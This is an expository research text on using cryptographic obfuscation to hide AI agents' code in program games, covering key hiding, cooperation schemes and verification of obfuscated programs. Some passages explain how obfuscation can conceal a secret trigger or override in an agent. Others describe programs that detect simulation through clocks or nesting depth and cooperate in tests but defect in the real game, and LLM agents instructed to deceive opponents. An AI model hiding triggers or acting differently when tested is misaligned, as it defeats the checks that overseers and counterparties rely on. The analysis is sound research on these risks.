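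The following invented example shows how the rule works for an agent's objective. A firm wants a plot of land for a warehouse, and its agent decides whether to accept a price. Prices are whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, in thousands of pounds. Program A reads:

```
# objective: the most profitable site for a warehouse
site_value    = 900   # what this site is worth to the firm
fallback_gain = 250   # net gain from the next-best site
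accept if site_value - price >= fallback_gain
otherwise refuse
```

Program B reads:

```
accept if price <= 650
otherwise refuse
```

Since 900 − 250 = 650, the two programs give the same answer at every price. Program A contains the firm's objective, which a seller could exploit by buying the fallback site, leaving the firm willing to pay up to 900. Program B contains none of this information. If the firm pads both programs to the same size, a seller cannot tell an obfuscated copy of A from an obfuscated copy of B, and so cannot extract the 900, the 250 or the plan for a warehouse. A firm with a site value of 800 and a fallback gain of 150 would also have an equivalent program.

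The seller can still find the limit of 650, because program B needs it as well.

The more situations a policy covers, the more of its owner's objective a rival may be able to work out from its behaviour. Suppose the agent also handles offers for half the site, which it values at half as much. It then accepts half the site for up to 450 − 250 = 200. A seller who discovers both limits, and guesses that the agent values half the site at half as much, can write *v* − *g* = 650 and *v*/2 − *g* = 200 for the site value *v* and the fallback gain *g*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *v*/2 = 450, so *v* = 900 and *g* = 250. The seller has inferred the objective from the agent's behaviour, even though the obfuscator has hidden all it can, since there is still an equivalent program that contains only the two limits.

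### Four kinds of secret

The land example involves two kinds of secret, the firm's reasoning and its price limit. Two more matter for agents: what a policy does on inputs that are very hard to find, and how large and slow the program is. The table below applies the working rule to all four.

| Secret | Example | What iO does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation details that never affect the output | Comments, unused branches, the method by which the owner computed the policy | Hides them, if the owner pads the program enough |
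| Facts fixed by ordinary behaviour | A price limit of 650, a concession threshold of 50 | Leaves them visible, because every equivalent program has them |
| Behaviour on rare inputs that are hard to find | The response to one random 128-bit code | Can hide it, even the fact that such a response exists, but gives no general guarantee for rules that cover many inputs |
| Size and running time | The number of gates, the length of a search | Leaves an upper bound visible, which the owner can raise by padding |

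iO is guaranteed to hide an implementation detail only if that detail never affects the output. Suppose an owner can compute a bargaining policy with either of two algorithms and wants to hide which one it used. iO hides the choice if both algorithms give the same response to every offer, but the guarantee doesn't cover them if they round even one price differently, because they then compute different functions.

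Indistinguishability obfuscation does not hide a concession threshold, because the threshold is part of the function the program computes. Any program that yields to threats above 50 and resists the rest has a threshold of 50, however its code is written.

Rare inputs are more complicated. Suppose the agent concedes to any demand that comes with a secret 128-bit code *p*, so that its owner can override it in an emergency. The simplest program compares the input with *p* directly, so anyone who reads it can see *p*. An equivalent program stores *v* = *f*(*p*), where *f* is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and checks whether *f*(*x*) = *v*. Nobody can feasibly recover *p* from this version, so under the rule, obfuscating the simple version with iO also protects *p*.

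iO even hides whether the agent has an override at all. To see why, suppose that a rival had a method for telling an obfuscated agent with the override from one without it. Somebody who knew only *v* could then use the method to find *p*. They would write a version of the agent in which the override works only for codes in the upper half of the range. If *p* lies in the upper half, this version computes the same function as the agent with the override. Otherwise the override never works, and the version computes the same function as the agent without it. By iO, the method would react to the obfuscated version as it reacts to whichever agent it matches, and so would reveal which half contains *p*. After 128 such halvings, with repeated trials at each step if the method is unreliable, only *p* would be left. But *f* is one-way, so no such method can exist.

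This is useful to the owner but worrying for anyone who has to trust the agent, because a harmful trigger could be hidden just as well.

The argument depends on *p* being random and long. A special rule for threats made on 29 February would rarely apply, but a rival could easily think to test it. The halving argument also covers only rules that apply to one input or a few. For rules that apply to a great many inputs, all of them hard to find, Barak and colleagues defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which iO alone isn't known to provide. Under this notion, anybody who can tell the obfuscations of two programs apart can also find an input on which the programs differ.

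The definition compares only circuits of equal size, so an owner should assume that a rival can see how large a program is, and therefore how long it takes to run, since a circuit's running time depends on its size. Suppose that an agent that plans ten moves ahead takes three million gates, and one that plans twelve moves ahead takes nine million. Padding both to ten million gates hides the difference in size but makes every run as slow as a ten-million-gate program. It does not hide the planning depth if the two agents ever choose different actions. A rival that finds a situation where the eleventh move matters can infer the depth from the agent's choice.

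### Why the guarantee is awkward for neural networks

A programmer can rewrite a short negotiation program and check that the new version is equivalent, but the owner of a trained neural network has a harder task. Suppose a firm trains a bargaining network on records of past deals, one of which is confidential, and wants to be sure that the published network doesn't reveal that record. The firm could compare it with a second network trained on all the other records, but the two will almost never agree on every input. If one puts the probability of accepting some offer at 0.7312 and the other at 0.7315, they compute different functions. Barak and colleagues had already noted that iO gives no a priori guarantee about programs that compute different functions.

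Differing-inputs obfuscation doesn't help here either. It protects a pair of programs only if it is hard to find an input on which their outputs differ, and anyone with both networks could find one by trying a few offers.

Some different networks do give exactly the same outputs. If a network's arithmetic uses whole numbers, the order of addition makes no difference, so shuffling the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs. iO therefore hides the order of the units, which owners are unlikely to care about.

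The best-possible guarantee still gives a network some protection. Researchers can sometimes work out what a network is computing from its internal values, and a rival might try the same on an agent. After iO with enough padding, the network is no easier to analyse than any other program of the padded size with exactly the same behaviour, including programs that look nothing like a network. But the owner has no way to show that at least one of those programs omits the confidential record. *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses machine-learning models as an example of this gap. An owner would like the obfuscated model to hide its training data unless the predictions give the data away, and iO is not known to ensure this.

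An owner could make exact agreement more likely by simplifying the network's outputs. If the published policy only accepts or refuses whole-number prices from 1 to 1,000, networks trained with and without the confidential record may well both accept everything up to 650 and refuse the rest. They would then be equivalent, and iO would hide whether the firm had used the record. But a rival could copy the whole policy by trying all 1,000 prices, so this approach suits an owner who wants to protect the training data but doesn't mind revealing the policy.

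### How cryptographers hide keys anyway

iO can protect an encryption key even though the key affects the program's output. Cryptographers do this with a technique called *puncturing*, which Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced. It removes from the program the one piece of information that an attacker would need, without changing what the program does.

Suppose that an agent sends encrypted reports to its owner. The owner wants a rival that holds a runnable copy of the agent, and so has the encryption program, to be unable to read a report sent by another copy. The program contains a secret key *K* and two standard tools. One is a generator *G* that stretches a random 128-bit string *r* into a 256-bit string that looks random. The other is a pseudo-random function *F*, which uses *K*. To encrypt a message *m*, the program picks a fresh *r* and sends the pair

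(*G*(*r*), *F*(*K*, *G*(*r*)) ⊕ *m*),

where ⊕ flips each bit of *m* at which the output of *F* has a 1. The owner, who knows *K*, computes the same value of *F* from the first half of the pair and flips the bits back. With open code, the rival could read *K* and do the same. So the owner obfuscates the encryption program with iO.

The proof that the report stays private changes the situation in small steps, none of which the rival can notice:

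1. Replace *G*(*r*) in the intercepted report with a truly random 256-bit string *y*. The rival cannot notice, because outputs of *G* look random.
2. Replace *K* in the program with a "punctured" key, which computes *F* correctly everywhere except at *y* and reveals nothing about the value there. The program only ever applies *F* to outputs of *G*. There are at most 2¹²⁸ of these among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that *y* is one of them is at most 1/2¹²⁸. Otherwise, the program with the punctured key computes the same function as before, and iO hides the change.
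3. Now the rival has no information about the value of *F* at *y*. The message is masked with bits that look random to it, so it learns nothing about *m*.

Since the rival couldn't notice any of the changes, it learns nothing about *m* in the original situation either. The punctured program exists only in the proof, so the owner never has to produce it.

iO cannot do this alone, because *G* and *F* both rely on one-way functions. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, explain why something extra is needed. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could quickly find the first equivalent circuit in dictionary order, so iO would exist. But one-way functions would not, and there would be no secure keys to hide. They also proved that the extra assumption can be weaker than it looks. Roughly, if iO exists and some problems in NP have no fast algorithm even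 with randomness, then one-way functions exist too.

Puncturing protects a value that the program never has to output. It suits encryption and signatures, where the programmer can design the program around the security proof, but it is much less useful for hiding an agent's decisions, which the program must output. If a keyed function determines when an agent bluffs, a rival with a runnable copy can run it on the current situation and see whether it bluffs.

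### Ideal obfuscation and the pseudorandom oracle

In their presentation of the work, Jain and colleagues call iO's guarantees "weak, unintuitive" and study a much stronger notion, *ideal obfuscation*. It requires a single simulator that, for any circuit, can produce a convincing fake of the whole obfuscated program using only queries to the circuit and the circuit's size. VBB obfuscation requires only matching one-bit answers. With ideal obfuscation, an owner would no longer need to look for equivalent programs. A network's training data, for example, would be safe unless queries could extract it.

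An obfuscated program is ordinarily a self-contained file. In that setting, this is impossible for any function that is hard to learn from queries, because the simulator could not produce a working copy of the function. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the obfuscated program query an outside service, which they call a pseudorandom oracle.

A user of the service chooses a key *k* for a pseudo-random function *F* and registers it, and the service returns a public label *h*, called a handle. Anyone who submits *h* and an input *x* gets back *F*(*k*, *x*). The owner knows *k*, so it can build the code of *F* into other cryptographic tools. The rival has only *h*, so it can request values of *F* but has no code to study. Jain and colleagues point out that this difference is essential. Cryptographers often use a simpler model, the random oracle, in which everybody can query a random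 function and nobody has its code. In that model, ideal obfuscation for all circuits is impossible under any assumptions.

Their obfuscated program is an encrypted tree with one branch for each possible input. To evaluate it, a user starts at the root and goes left or right according to each input bit. At every step, the information needed to continue is masked with a value of *F*, which the user has to request from the service. The output *C*(*x*) is at the end of the branch, masked in the same way. In the security proof, the simulator answers these requests in place of the service. The requests show which branch the rival is following, so the simulator can query the real circuit on that one input and choose a reply that makes the right output appear. The fake program therefore never has to contain the whole function.

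The construction also uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one chosen function of the hidden data and nothing else. Cryptographers can build this from well-studied assumptions. The pseudorandom oracle is a much bigger assumption, because no such service exists. The proposed substitute is a hash function such as SHA-3, a public standard for turning data of any length into a short random-looking string. The owner would pick a random *k*, use *k* itself as the handle, and define *F*(*k*, *x*) as the SHA-3 hash of *k* followed by *x*. The rival would then have the full code of *F*, so one has to assume that the code is useless to it except for computing hashes.

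Jain and colleagues argue that assuming ideal obfuscation for natural programs is no "crazier" than treating a hash function as a random oracle. Widely used systems, including the TLS protocol that secures web connections, rely on security arguments that do the latter. Cryptographers have built artificial schemes for which such arguments fail, but they still regard the arguments as better than no proof. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) has since used Jain and colleagues' model to obtain iO for general circuits from lattice-based cryptography.

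Replacing the service with SHA-3 brings back the impossibility result, however. In the model, the circuits that the owner obfuscates cannot call the service, but their obfuscated versions must. A circuit therefore cannot run an obfuscated program that it receives as input, which blocks the attack of running a program on its own code. With SHA-3 in place of the service, a circuit can run the obfuscated program, and the attack by Barak and colleagues works again. Jain and colleagues treat such "self-eating" programs as contrived, but the team agents from the previous section are of this kind. We can infer that the case for relying on ideal obfuscation is fairly good for a policy that only reads prices or threats, and much weaker for one that tests its opponent's program on secret inputs.

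Jain and colleagues also suggest a physical version, in which a simple hardware token holds *k* and computes *F*. The rival would then get both a file and a device, and would need the device for every run.

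## Which cooperation schemes still work when the rival's code can be run but not read?

Suppose two agents play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gives the other an obfuscated copy of its program that can be run but not read. Whether they can still cooperate depends on how each program uses the opponent's code. A program may compare the code with its own, search for proofs about it, give it to a language model, or simply run it. Programs that only run the code can still do so after obfuscation, but the others lose most of what they relied on.

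### Comparing the code

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, fails. An obfuscator makes random choices, so two owners who obfuscate the same program separately get different files. Each CliqueBot then finds that the other's file differs from its own, and defects.

The owners could obfuscate CliqueBot once and both submit the resulting file. But the owner who made the file would know everything in it, and the other owner would have to let a program it cannot read act on its behalf.

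Looser comparisons, such as searching the rival's code for cooperative text, don't help either. Filan took part in a tournament of short JavaScript programs in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for text that on its own would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament whose winner, he thought, contained the text that others searched for and defected anyway. Obfuscation would remove such text from honest programs, but a dishonest owner could still add it to theirs.

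### Proving what the opponent will do

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that reason about each other's source code. The simplest one cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* calls this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation".

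```
input: the opponent's program
search for a proof that the opponent's program
    cooperates with this program
if there is one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it would need a proof that the program cooperates, and a false statement has no proof. It is less obvious how two copies of DUPOC behave, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles the question. Let *P* be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".

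1. If *P* has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so *P* is true.
2. Anyone who knows DUPOC's code can prove step 1.
3. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", one can also prove *P*.
4. So *P* has a proof, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

A search through all possible proofs might never end, but Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works if DUPOC considers only proofs up to some large length, such as a million characters. Duclaux and colleagues call even this limited search computationally impractical. They used proof-checking software to establish how such programs play against each other without running them.

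DUPOC still works if the opponent's programmer used different words, but step 2 requires code that one can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Obfuscated code should be even harder to prove things about, since it is designed to resist analysis.

For some statements about obfuscated code, no fast method of finding proofs can exist. As the previous section explained, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides whether an agent has a secret override code. If a method could quickly prove "no code triggers an override" for every obfuscated agent that lacks an override code, it would reveal which agents have one, and iO rules that out.

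Running a program on a single input does prove what it does on that input. But the proof is as long as the run, and when two programs search for proofs about each other, running one means carrying out its entire search. Löb's theorem avoids the need to run that search, but using it requires knowing from the opponent's code what the opponent is searching for.

A program that finds no proof takes its default action. Duclaux and colleagues study DUPOC alongside its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. They show that DUPOC defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, so with the payoffs used here DUPOC gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. They argue that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions, and DUPOC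 cannot be the one that cooperates with a defector. We can infer that if obfuscation makes all these proof searches fail, DUPOC will defect against everyone and CupodBot will cooperate with everyone, including opponents that exploit it.

If a theorem guarantees that an obfuscated file always computes the same function as its source, the owner could prove that the file cooperates by proving that the source does. However, this proof would contain the source, so publishing it would undo the obfuscation. The owner would need to convince the rival that the proof exists without showing it, and the rival's program would have to accept this kind of evidence.

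It would be simpler to leave the search readable and hide only what happens when it fails:

```
search for a proof that the opponent's program
    cooperates with this program
if there is one: cooperate
otherwise: do what the hidden part decides
```

This design is an inference from Löb's argument, which uses only the readable lines. Two such agents would cooperate even though neither could read the other's hidden part. If the hidden part cooperates with probability *q*, a rival that always defects gets 1 + 3*q* on average. That is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if *q* is below 2/3.

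### Language models that read code

Language models can reason about code without formal proofs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this on 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. One variant of the test removed the comments and replaced the class names, and another replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

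| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), answering directly | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the last version "obfuscated", but it keeps every loop and condition where the programmer put it. A cryptographic obfuscator also replaces the structure, so the small drop for the best models doesn't mean they could read its output. The results do show that renaming alone protects a policy poorly. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably read renamed code even better.

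In another experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game against each other. In the coin game, a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each agent could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents told to cooperate honestly mostly added countermeasures, and they did most of the imitating of opponents' code.

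In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini the source code of one player's program and asked it to write the best reply. They ran the reply against that program, reported errors and scores to the model, and repeated the process for each player in turn. In three games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best joint outcome almost at once. In a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, some runs came close to the best score of about 0.554, but the average score was unstable and fell in the later stages.

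If the programs were obfuscated, the models in both studies could still run the opponent's code but could no longer read it. In Lin and colleagues' method, the model would still get scores from test games, but it would have to learn from the opponent's behaviour alone.

### Running the opponent

Oesterheld proposed a program that relies only on behaviour in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It is known as the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

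```
input: the opponent's program
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program
           and choose the same action
```

Without the ε line, two FairBots would run each other forever. The line gives every nested run a probability ε of cooperating immediately. When one does, the chain ends and each program further up copies the cooperation, so two FairBots always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

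To see whether an opponent could do better by defecting, suppose that it cooperates with FairBot with probability *p*. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the opponent, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent gains 1 whenever it defects and 3 whenever FairBot cooperates. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − *p*) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε).

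If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *p*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, the opponent gets 3 whatever it does.

A smaller ε reduces the gain from defecting but makes the chain of runs longer on average. A chain has *n* nested runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿε, so the average is (1 − ε)/ε.

| ε | Average number of nested runs | Payoff of an opponent that always defects | FairBot's payoff against that opponent |
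|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.05, FairBot needs about 19 nested runs on average, and about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100.

FairBot runs the opponent's program but never examines its text. Cooper and colleagues call programs of this kind *simulationist*. Such a program uses the other players' programs only by running them, and only on inputs that are themselves submitted programs or simulationist ones. It therefore responds in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. An obfuscator changes a program's text but keeps its behaviour, so in principle the equilibria of simulationist programs remain equilibria after obfuscation.

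Obfuscating FairBot can stop some programs from cooperating with it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* proves that FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other. DUPOC can prove from FairBot's code that FairBot will copy its move, so it cooperates as it would with a copy of itself. If FairBot's code is unreadable, DUPOC will probably find no such proof and will defect. FairBot runs DUPOC and copies its move, so it will defect too, except with probability ε. FairBot's owner would do better to leave its few lines of code readable, since they contain nothing worth hiding.

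### Testing more than once and playing in groups

In some games, a single test run is not enough to ensure cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player who has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money to 6, and player 2 can then be fair and return 4 or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the result is "fair". Player 2 then gains by being greedy a quarter of the time. It receives the money with probability 3/4 and keeps an average of 3 dollars when it does, so it expects 2.25 dollars, compared with 2 if it is always fair.

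If player 1 runs the program twice, with independent random choices, and sends the money only if both results are "fair", any amount of greed lowers player 2's expected payoff, so the fair outcome is an equilibrium. A runnable copy lets player 1 repeat the test without the owner's help.

In larger groups, the number of runs can grow exponentially. If each of three FairBots runs both of the others, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is almost two for small ε. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues let all programs see the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε.

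Suppose ε = 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The count is three, so the program reconstructs three earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game. For round one, it runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.02, where the count is zero and they act immediately. For round two, it runs them on the sequence starting at 0.88, and for round three, on the sequence starting at 0.31. It then chooses its action in response to this history. Every simulated program has a lower count than the one that runs it, so the process always ends.

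With shared random numbers, these programs support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows for open code, but each player must get strictly more than its punishment payoff, rather than at least that much. Players can also coordinate their random choices, which the original theorem did not allow.

Some of these agreements become impossible without shared random numbers. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

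Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each chain of simulations. The other two programs use their own random numbers, so each independently detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, and both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 can then expect 10.75 pieces, or about 10.66 if the others respond by defecting instead. Either is better than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

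Cooper and colleagues prove that simulationist programs that always reach a decision, whatever the others choose, cannot sustain full cooperation in this setting without shared random numbers. They also prove that this limit does not apply to games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, agents with runnable copies of each other's code could use a public source of random numbers that publishes its values after everyone has submitted a program.

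### Two circuits cannot read each other

The theory of simulation-based programs assumes that each program can take the other as input, but most results on obfuscation concern circuits with a fixed number of input bits. A circuit's file is too long to fit into its own input, an obstacle that also came up in the impossibility proof for circuits. Two such agents therefore cannot both take the other's file as input, because each file would have to be longer than the other. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for neural networks that take each other's parameters as input, where each network has to grow to process the other.

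One solution is to obfuscate Turing machines, which have a fixed amount of code but accept inputs of any length. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) constructs such an obfuscator from iO for circuits and other standard assumptions. Earlier constructions had to assume that the circuit obfuscator could resist attackers with much more than polynomial time.

The guarantee is narrower than that of ordinary iO. It covers two machines only if their equivalence can be proved in Cook's theory PV, a limited system of arithmetic designed for reasoning about fast computations. Such a proof should be easy for the two land-buying programs in the previous section, since it only has to rearrange an inequality. But the owner of a trained policy may not know whether a proof exists for the policy and some equivalent program that omits its secrets.

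Obfuscating the whole agent also makes nested runs very slow. Agent A has to run B inside its own obfuscated computation, B has to run A inside that, and so on. If obfuscation slowed every computation by a factor of only ten, the innermost of 19 nested runs would be slower by a factor of 10¹⁹.

A more practical design would keep the loop that runs the opponent readable and hide only the part that makes the decision:

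```
readable part:
    with probability ε: history = empty
    otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program
               and let history = its action
hidden part:
    choose an action based on history
```

The hidden part takes only a short, fixed-length input, so an obfuscated circuit is enough. If the opponent's program has the same form, the nested runs take place in ordinary code, and each run incurs the slowdown from obfuscation only once.

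With more than two players, the loop can also store and reuse results. In a three-player game with a count of 19, the method of Cooper and colleagues requires about 275 billion runs if every program repeats its simulations from scratch, but only 57 of those runs are distinct. They show that storing results keeps the average running time manageable. But if the runs take place inside obfuscated programs, an outside loop cannot detect the repeats.

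The drawback is that a rival can separate the hidden part from the loop and call it directly. This reveals little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the history is a single action. In a negotiation, the history might be a series of offers, and the rival could invent any series and see how the agent would respond.

### Whoever runs the copy supplies the coins

FairBot has to make a random choice, but a file has no randomness of its own. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* models this by giving the program a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε = 1/32, for example, FairBot cooperates outright when the first five bits are all 0. Cooper and colleagues do the same with sequences of random numbers, and their method works only if whoever runs a simulation can choose the sequence.

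We can infer that a rival with a runnable copy of this kind can inspect every random branch of a policy. Suppose an agent accepts an unfavourable offer 60% of the time, by checking whether a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. If the rival runs the copy with randomly drawn numbers, it needs about 2,400 runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of one percentage point. If it chooses the numbers itself, it can try 0.5, then 0.75, halving the remaining range each time, and locate the cutoff to within a thousandth in ten runs.

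The owner could have the program generate its random numbers from a hidden key and the opponent's code, but then the program would make the same choice every time it met the same opponent. If two FairBots did this with ε = 0.05, there would be a 90% chance that neither took the ε branch, and they would run each other forever.

Adding a counter to the input that goes up by one with each nested run would solve this, because the key would produce a fresh number each time. The rival could choose the counter value but not the random number it produces, so it would again have to estimate the rate from thousands of runs. The real game would have to start from a counter value that nobody could predict. Otherwise, the rival could run the copy with that value and see the agent's move in advance.

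Obfuscation also interferes with a safeguard in the shared-randomness scheme, where programs have private random numbers as well as shared ones. A program that used its private numbers could act differently in the real game than in a simulation, so the other programs need to be able to punish it for doing so. No general method can determine whether a program's output depends on these numbers, so Cooper and colleagues have the simulator check whether the program reads the memory that contains them.

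Checking whether a program uses private random numbers takes more than black-box access, since the simulator must monitor the program as it runs. An obfuscated circuit processes all its inputs on every run, so the check would either flag every program or reveal nothing. The readable loop offers a way around this, because everyone can see that a hidden part with no input for private random numbers isn't using any.

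### How much does a program need to know about its opponent?

A rival with a runnable copy of an agent has information about its behaviour but not its text. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much such partial information programs need to cooperate. In their model, described in the first section, a program receives a belief about which program it is facing. They used a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CupodBot and one that always defects, and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, each lowered by 1.

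Each program computes what it would do against every candidate that its belief includes as a possible opponent. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a threshold that Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They derived both behavioural beliefs, which treat two programs as similar if they choose the same action against most opponents, and syntactic beliefs, which treat them as similar if their source code is similar.

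With both behavioural and syntactic beliefs, full cooperation appears suddenly once transparency reaches a threshold. With behavioural beliefs and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which higher-earning programs spread reaches it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for behavioural beliefs and 0.07 for syntactic ones. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency to cooperate fully, with either kind of belief.

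The behavioural results are encouraging for runnable copies, because a rival can observe behaviour without reading any code. Cooperation based on behaviour needed somewhat more transparency, but it didn't need certainty unless the programs were written to require it. The exact thresholds matter less, since they depend on a small library and on an assumption about an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption and still found cooperation at high transparency, but no single threshold.

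These programs also have an advantage over a rival with an obfuscated file, because they have the code of all eight programs the opponent could be and can search for proofs about each one. A program can still cooperate with a defector, because it may prove that some of the candidates cooperate when the actual opponent is not one of them.

Duclaux and colleagues also warn about testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, because its owner can change what it does on any other input without being noticed. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't tell them apart from the real game. A runnable copy makes such tests easier to arrange, because the rival can run the copy on the same program the rival will submit. But the result is useful only if the copy is the program that will actually play.

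## How can an agent trust an obfuscated program it is given?

Obfuscation protects the owner of a program, but it prevents the recipient from checking the program by reading it. Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues remark in *Verifiable Functional Encryption* that a sensible first response to such a file is to run away, since it might contain anything. Even if the recipient runs the file and sees "cooperate", the owner may play the real game with a different program. The program may also behave differently in tests, or react to a secret input that the tests didn't include.

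### Is the copy the program that will play?

In an online Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 21 entries, each program received its opponent's source code. Before the deadline, one entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but submitted one that defected only against those opponents. The announcement could mislead other programmers, but their programs still received the real code, because the organiser ran the submitted files and gave each program its opponent's file. Most agents have no such organiser, and one participant in a similar discussion argued that seeing an opponent's code is useless without one.

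A *commitment* does part of the organiser's job. It is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but the owner can't later claim that it was computed from a different one. If the rival already has the obfuscated copy, the copy doesn't need to be hidden, so a public hash of it is enough. Either one records which file the owner promised to run, but doesn't stop the owner from running another.

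The rival can check whether the owner followed the shared program by running its copy on the input from the real game and comparing the result with the owner's action. The rival needs the complete input, including any random numbers, and can check only after the move. The check therefore deters cheating only if a mismatch has consequences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner that secretly switches to defection gets 4 instead of 3, so losing a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to deter it.

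If the rival has no copy to rerun, the owner can attach a proof of correct execution to each action. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for machine-learning models. The owner commits to the model's parameters, the client sends a query, and the owner returns the answer with a proof that the committed parameters produce it. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning it convinces the client that this is true but reveals nothing else about the parameters. However, the client must know the model's architecture.

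Such a proof shows what the program outputs, but the owner could prove that its agent chose "cooperate" and then defect by hand. To prevent this, the proven output has to be the move itself. For example, a payment system could transfer money only when it receives a valid proof.

An obfuscated program could also sign its own outputs with a hidden key. But an owner that obfuscated the program alone would know the key and could sign any action. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes that several parties obfuscate the program jointly, which is secure as long as at least one of them is honest. The two agents' owners could be among these parties. A blockchain could then check the program's outputs with about as much computation as checking a signature takes. The design is still a roadmap and has not been built into a working system.

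Another option is *hardware attestation*. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When this area loads a program, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The rival can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip has loaded the promised program. The rival still has to trust the manufacturer, assume the owner hasn't extracted the key, and make sure the chip's output determines the move.

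### Can the program tell that it is being tested?

Even if the copy and the deployed program are identical, the program might cooperate in tests and defect in the game. Participants in the tournament discussed several ways to do this. Each program had ten seconds to decide, so a program could check the clock when it started and defect if the time was early enough to indicate that it was the original. A copy that started later, inside an opponent's simulation, would cooperate. A program could also check how many nested calls it was running under. Someone also imagined a "PoltergeistBot", which always defects but takes over any program that tries to simulate it and forces that program to cooperate.

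These tricks all need something besides the opponent's code, such as a clock or access to the program that runs the simulation. If a program *p* receives only the opponent's program *x* and some random numbers *r*, its action in the game is *p*(*x*, *r*), so a test with the same *x* and *r* must give the same result.

One participant noted that a tester can run the opponent's program in an emulator with a fake clock, for example one that runs much faster than real time. Faking the clock is easier with an obfuscated circuit, because a circuit responds only to its input bits. A clock reading would have to be one of those inputs, so the tester could set it to the value it will have in the game. A program with a network connection is harder to test, because its owner could signal it when the real game starts.

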